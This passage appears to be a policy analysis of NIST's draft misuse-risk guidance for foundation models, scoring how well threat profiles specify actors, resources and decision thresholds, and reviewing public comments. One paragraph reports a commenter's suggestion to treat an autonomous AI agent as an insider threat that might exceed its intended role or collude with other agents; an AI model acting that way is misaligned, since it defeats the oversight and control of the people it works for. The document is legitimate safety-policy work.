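|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1: "expertise, resources, and time available to those of a relevant threat actor" | 1: the same words | 2: "Scientific expertise and laboratory experience" | 2: "the expected level of expertise of the threat actor" |
| Time and money | 1: "the effort that could be applied by a threat actor" | 1: "the resources that could be applied by a threat actor" | 2: "Available time" and "financial resources" | 1: "the resources they are willing to expend" |
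| Access and tools | 1: "access to the weights of a model" | 1: "each level of access to a model that a threat actor might have" | 2: "Ability to access and use foundation models" | 1: "How the model would be used by the threat actor" |
| Task and criterion | 1: "the malicious tasks that the threat actor might accomplish" | 1: "the chain of tasks required to realize harm" | 1: "threat scenarios across different agent types and intended outcomes" | 2: "The level of model performance necessary for the threat scenario" |
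| Without the model | 1: "alternative resources that are available to that actor" | 1: "alternative tools already available to threat actors" | 1: "beyond baseline capabilities" | 2: "beyond what existing tools currently provide" |
| Decisive result | 1: "Define a risk threshold for each identified threat profile" | 0: "if subsequent measurements suggest mitigations are not adequate" | 1: "sufficient to rule out concerning effect sizes" | 0: "some evidence that it is unlikely to be significantly more capable" |
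| Total out of 12 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

The main text of the second draft scores slightly lower than the first draft because it has no threshold for each profile, though this doesn't make it worse overall. The chain of tasks is an improvement, but it earns no extra point here because it doesn't include a criterion for success.

The chemical and biological appendix describes the actor well but the test poorly. In the cyber appendix, the test is well described, and the actor's deadlines are missing. A developer that combined the better entry from each row would have a profile that scores 11. For a harm without an appendix, such as sexual images of real people, the developer has only the main text, which scores 5.

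An evaluator needs all six items, so the totals shouldn't be read as percentages of a usable profile. A precise account of the actor's skill, for example, doesn't help an evaluator choose a time limit.

The chemical and biological appendix gets a point for identifying a decisive result, though it does so almost incidentally. If a developer publishes its sample-size calculation, readers can see what size of effect it considered worrying. But the developer might have chosen that size to fit its recruitment budget, and it hasn't committed to doing anything if the study finds an effect that large.

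### Checking the likely weaknesses

Neither draft gives a range for an actor's time or money. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's most specific descriptions are "some funding" for a violent group and "limited" resources for a lone actor. The few figures in the appendices are for other things, such as teams of two or three in an uplift study, or the 20% of an attacker's operating time in the automation example. Two developers could therefore follow the guidance, assume very different budgets and get results that can't be compared.

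Neither draft contains a completed profile in its main text or appendices. The second draft includes parts of one, such as types of actor, scenarios and lists of tasks, but the institute never connects an actor to a series of tasks, the model's role in them and a resulting harm, so developers have no example of how much detail is enough.

In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute refers readers to companies' own policies for examples. An endnote to the "list of key threat profiles" cites the 2023 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and 2024 documents from Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic. The second draft has no endnote at that point.

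Those versions are too old to show which actors OpenAI and Anthropic have in mind now, or whether the tests in their 2026 system cards (the reports that accompany new models) match those actors. Readers would have to check the current documents for the actor named in each threshold, and then for the people, time limit and model access in the test that the company cites as evidence. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, is relevant to a threshold about novices but not to one about trained scientists or states. If the model takes a test alone, there are no participants to compare with the actor in the threshold, so the company also needs to explain what the score implies for that actor.

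The second draft also has no decision level. Under Practice 2.2, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends documenting "concrete steps" to take if measurements suggest that the mitigations are inadequate, but a developer can do this without saying what result would trigger those steps. Appendix B similarly lists stopping development as a mitigation for a model with "significant" misuse risk, but doesn't define "significant". The strongest step it describes is delaying the model, whereas the first draft included not developing it at all.

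A decision level would be especially useful when tests disagree. The institute warns that the same model can get different results with different tools or grading methods. It advises developers to err on the side of caution but doesn't say how cautious to be. If a model fails a laboratory study but passes an expert review, one developer might delay the release and another might add a filter, and each could call its choice cautious.

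The complaint that the appendices only describe what organizations "can" do is partly right, because the subsections on writing threat profiles use "can" and "may" throughout. But NIST uses "should" elsewhere in the appendices, for example when it tells developers to base evaluations on real evidence where possible and to consider attackers' resources when judging the protections meant to stop them.

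The whole document is voluntary, so the choice of verb has no legal effect, but it does affect what an outsider can criticize. Every score of 2 in the table comes from a passage that a developer can ignore without departing from the guidance. The main text uses direct instructions, such as "Identify" and "Assess", but scores only 5. The institute could fix much of this by moving the four chemical and biological dimensions and the cyber appendix's performance level into Practice 1.2.

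### What commenters said about the second draft

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that works on digital civil rights, had the most to say about who should write threat profiles. It wanted NIST to encourage developers to consult independent experts. Developers may have good reasons to use their own staff, since an accurate profile might require information they can't safely share, but employees have an interest in the result. The center thought developers could protect that information and still consult outsiders.

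It also called for involving social scientists, because they are better placed than technical researchers to study how malicious actors behave. One of its examples was information on the most common kinds of sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, and how people make and spread them. This would be particularly useful because the institute provides no appendix for that harm. A social scientist who has studied the people sharing such images could tell an evaluator how skilled they are, what software they already use and how much effort they make, which a model developer would probably have to guess.

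The center's advice on documentation doesn't mention profiles, but it applies to them too. The center warned that vague documents often fail to achieve their purpose, and recommended that developers write them together with the people who will use them, who in the case of profiles include evaluators. A developer could ask an evaluator to write a test plan from a draft profile. The evaluator's questions would show the developer what the profile is missing.

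The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) focuses on the chemical and biological appendix. The center wanted the advice on profiles to give more prominence to accidental harm. It argued that because most people use models for beneficial work, many harmful cases will be accidents. For example, a model might give a scientist instructions for a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic.

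Accidents are a serious risk, but they would need a separate kind of profile. A test for accidents would use ordinary scientists asking ordinary questions, and count how often the model's mistakes put someone in danger. Adding accidents to a profile of a malicious actor would make it harder to tell which people to recruit for the test.

The center also wanted the scenarios to mention the return of extinct pathogens, such as smallpox. The institute's category of known transmissible agents arguably covers these already, but naming them would still help. People have no natural immunity to them and treatments might not be available, so the harm could be far greater than from a disease that is still circulating.

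Several of the center's other requests would make tests more informative:

- *Safeguards.* Uplift studies could include groups using versions of the model with different levels of protection. This would show which protections work against the actor in the profile, but each version needs its own participants. With 73 people per group, testing three versions against a control group would take 292.
- *Specialized tools.* Evaluators should examine whether general-purpose models help people use specialized biological AI models, which non-experts often find difficult. A profile that lists only a chatbot under the actor's tools would miss this.
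- *Decisions.* NIST should link mitigations to levels of risk or harm. This comes close to asking for a decisive result.

The center feared that developers might run risky experiments to confirm that a red team had uncovered a dangerous ability, and it wanted NIST to advise against directly testing the synthesis of dangerous, transmissible agents. A profile with the success criterion "produces a viable pathogen" could encourage such an experiment, so the criterion should instead name the harmless substitute that evaluators will use.

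The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) doesn't mention threat profiles. Its most closely related points are about insiders and monitoring. It suggests that NIST treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, since an autonomous agent might go beyond its intended role or collude with other agents. It also proposes a new Practice 6.6, under which developers would study the misuse they detect, the misuse that at first escapes detection, and the reasons mitigations fail. Cases that at first escaped detection would be valuable evidence of an actor's skill, although the paper doesn't suggest using them this way.

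Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), a summary of the policy group's response, doesn't mention threat profiles either. The first of its five requests asks companies to decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it, which would restore the advance commitment that the first draft's thresholds offered. The group also asked for an appendix with examples of deployment at different levels of access, which would help profile writers describe what an actor could access.

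The three letters and the Center for AI Policy's summary contain no requests for ranges of time or money, or for a completed profile. This is only weak evidence that developers can manage without them, because the four organizations are mainly concerned with policy and security. An evaluator choosing a time limit would be more likely to notice the problem.

### The case for leaving detail out

There are four main reasons for keeping profiles general: details could help attackers, models and threats change quickly, developers differ, and government agencies have the best information. Each reason applies much more to some of the six items than to others. The table gives a judgement for each.

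| Item | Could it help an attacker? | Does it date quickly? | Does it differ between developers? | Would an agency know more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Time and money | No | No | No | Often |
| Access and tools | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Task and criterion | Yes, especially in biology | Sometimes | Rarely | Often |
| Without the model | Rarely | Yes | No | Sometimes |
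| Decisive result | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | No |

The best reason for leaving something out is that it could help attackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns in the chemical and biological appendix that pieces of information might be harmful when combined, and that export controls or rules on dangerous research may limit what developers can disclose. But an attacker learns nothing useful from reading that a developer tested biology graduates who had six months and $20,000.

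A result that decides whether a company restricts an ability can be more sensitive. If the company announces that it restricts a particular ability only above a certain score, attackers may work out which abilities it has left open. The company could put that result in the confidential version and publish the rest.

A detailed profile is risky mainly if it is published, and a developer can write one for its own evaluators and keep it private. A private profile could still leak, which is why the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted cybersecurity standards for sensitive material that developers share with a limited group. NIST could have published a completed profile for a familiar crime, such as phishing, without creating this risk.

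Details about tools and baselines can be out of date within months, but details about the actor, such as a biology degree and six months to spare, change little from year to year. A developer can date the items that change and review those most often. A vague description such as "limited resources" seems to last longer only because no new case will ever clearly contradict it.

This argument is stronger for NIST's own text, because a list of current AI tools in the January 2025 draft would now mislead people. That is a reason for NIST to omit such a list, but not to omit an instruction for developers to write their own.

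SIIA objected that the first draft presumed dual-use models were uniform. Some of the six items do vary between developers. An actor can download and retrain one company's model, but may have only monitored access to another's. Two companies may also reasonably make different decisions after the same evaluation result if one can verify its users and the other can't.

The same ransomware group could try every model on the market, so several developers could share a description of its skill, budget and existing tools. A small company would then only need to add its own access conditions and decisive result. Sharing would also make the companies' tests easier to compare.

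Specialized biological models are a harder case. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted NIST to extend the guidance to the most capable of them, but acknowledged that some practices might not suit them. A novice might be unable to operate such a model, so its developer would need a profile of an expert, or of a novice helped by a general-purpose model. That profile would need just as much detail.

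An evaluator can set up a test from a conditional profile, like those in the section on actors. The profile's assumptions may be wrong, and a developer that invented a violent group's budget could test for an attacker who doesn't exist. But a government agency may know the real figure, and if the developer writes its assumptions down, the agency can later say whether they were too high or too low.

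Agencies also can't decide how a company would respond to a bad result. Even with a classified profile, a developer still has to choose which result would make it delay a release, and it can do that before the agency replies.
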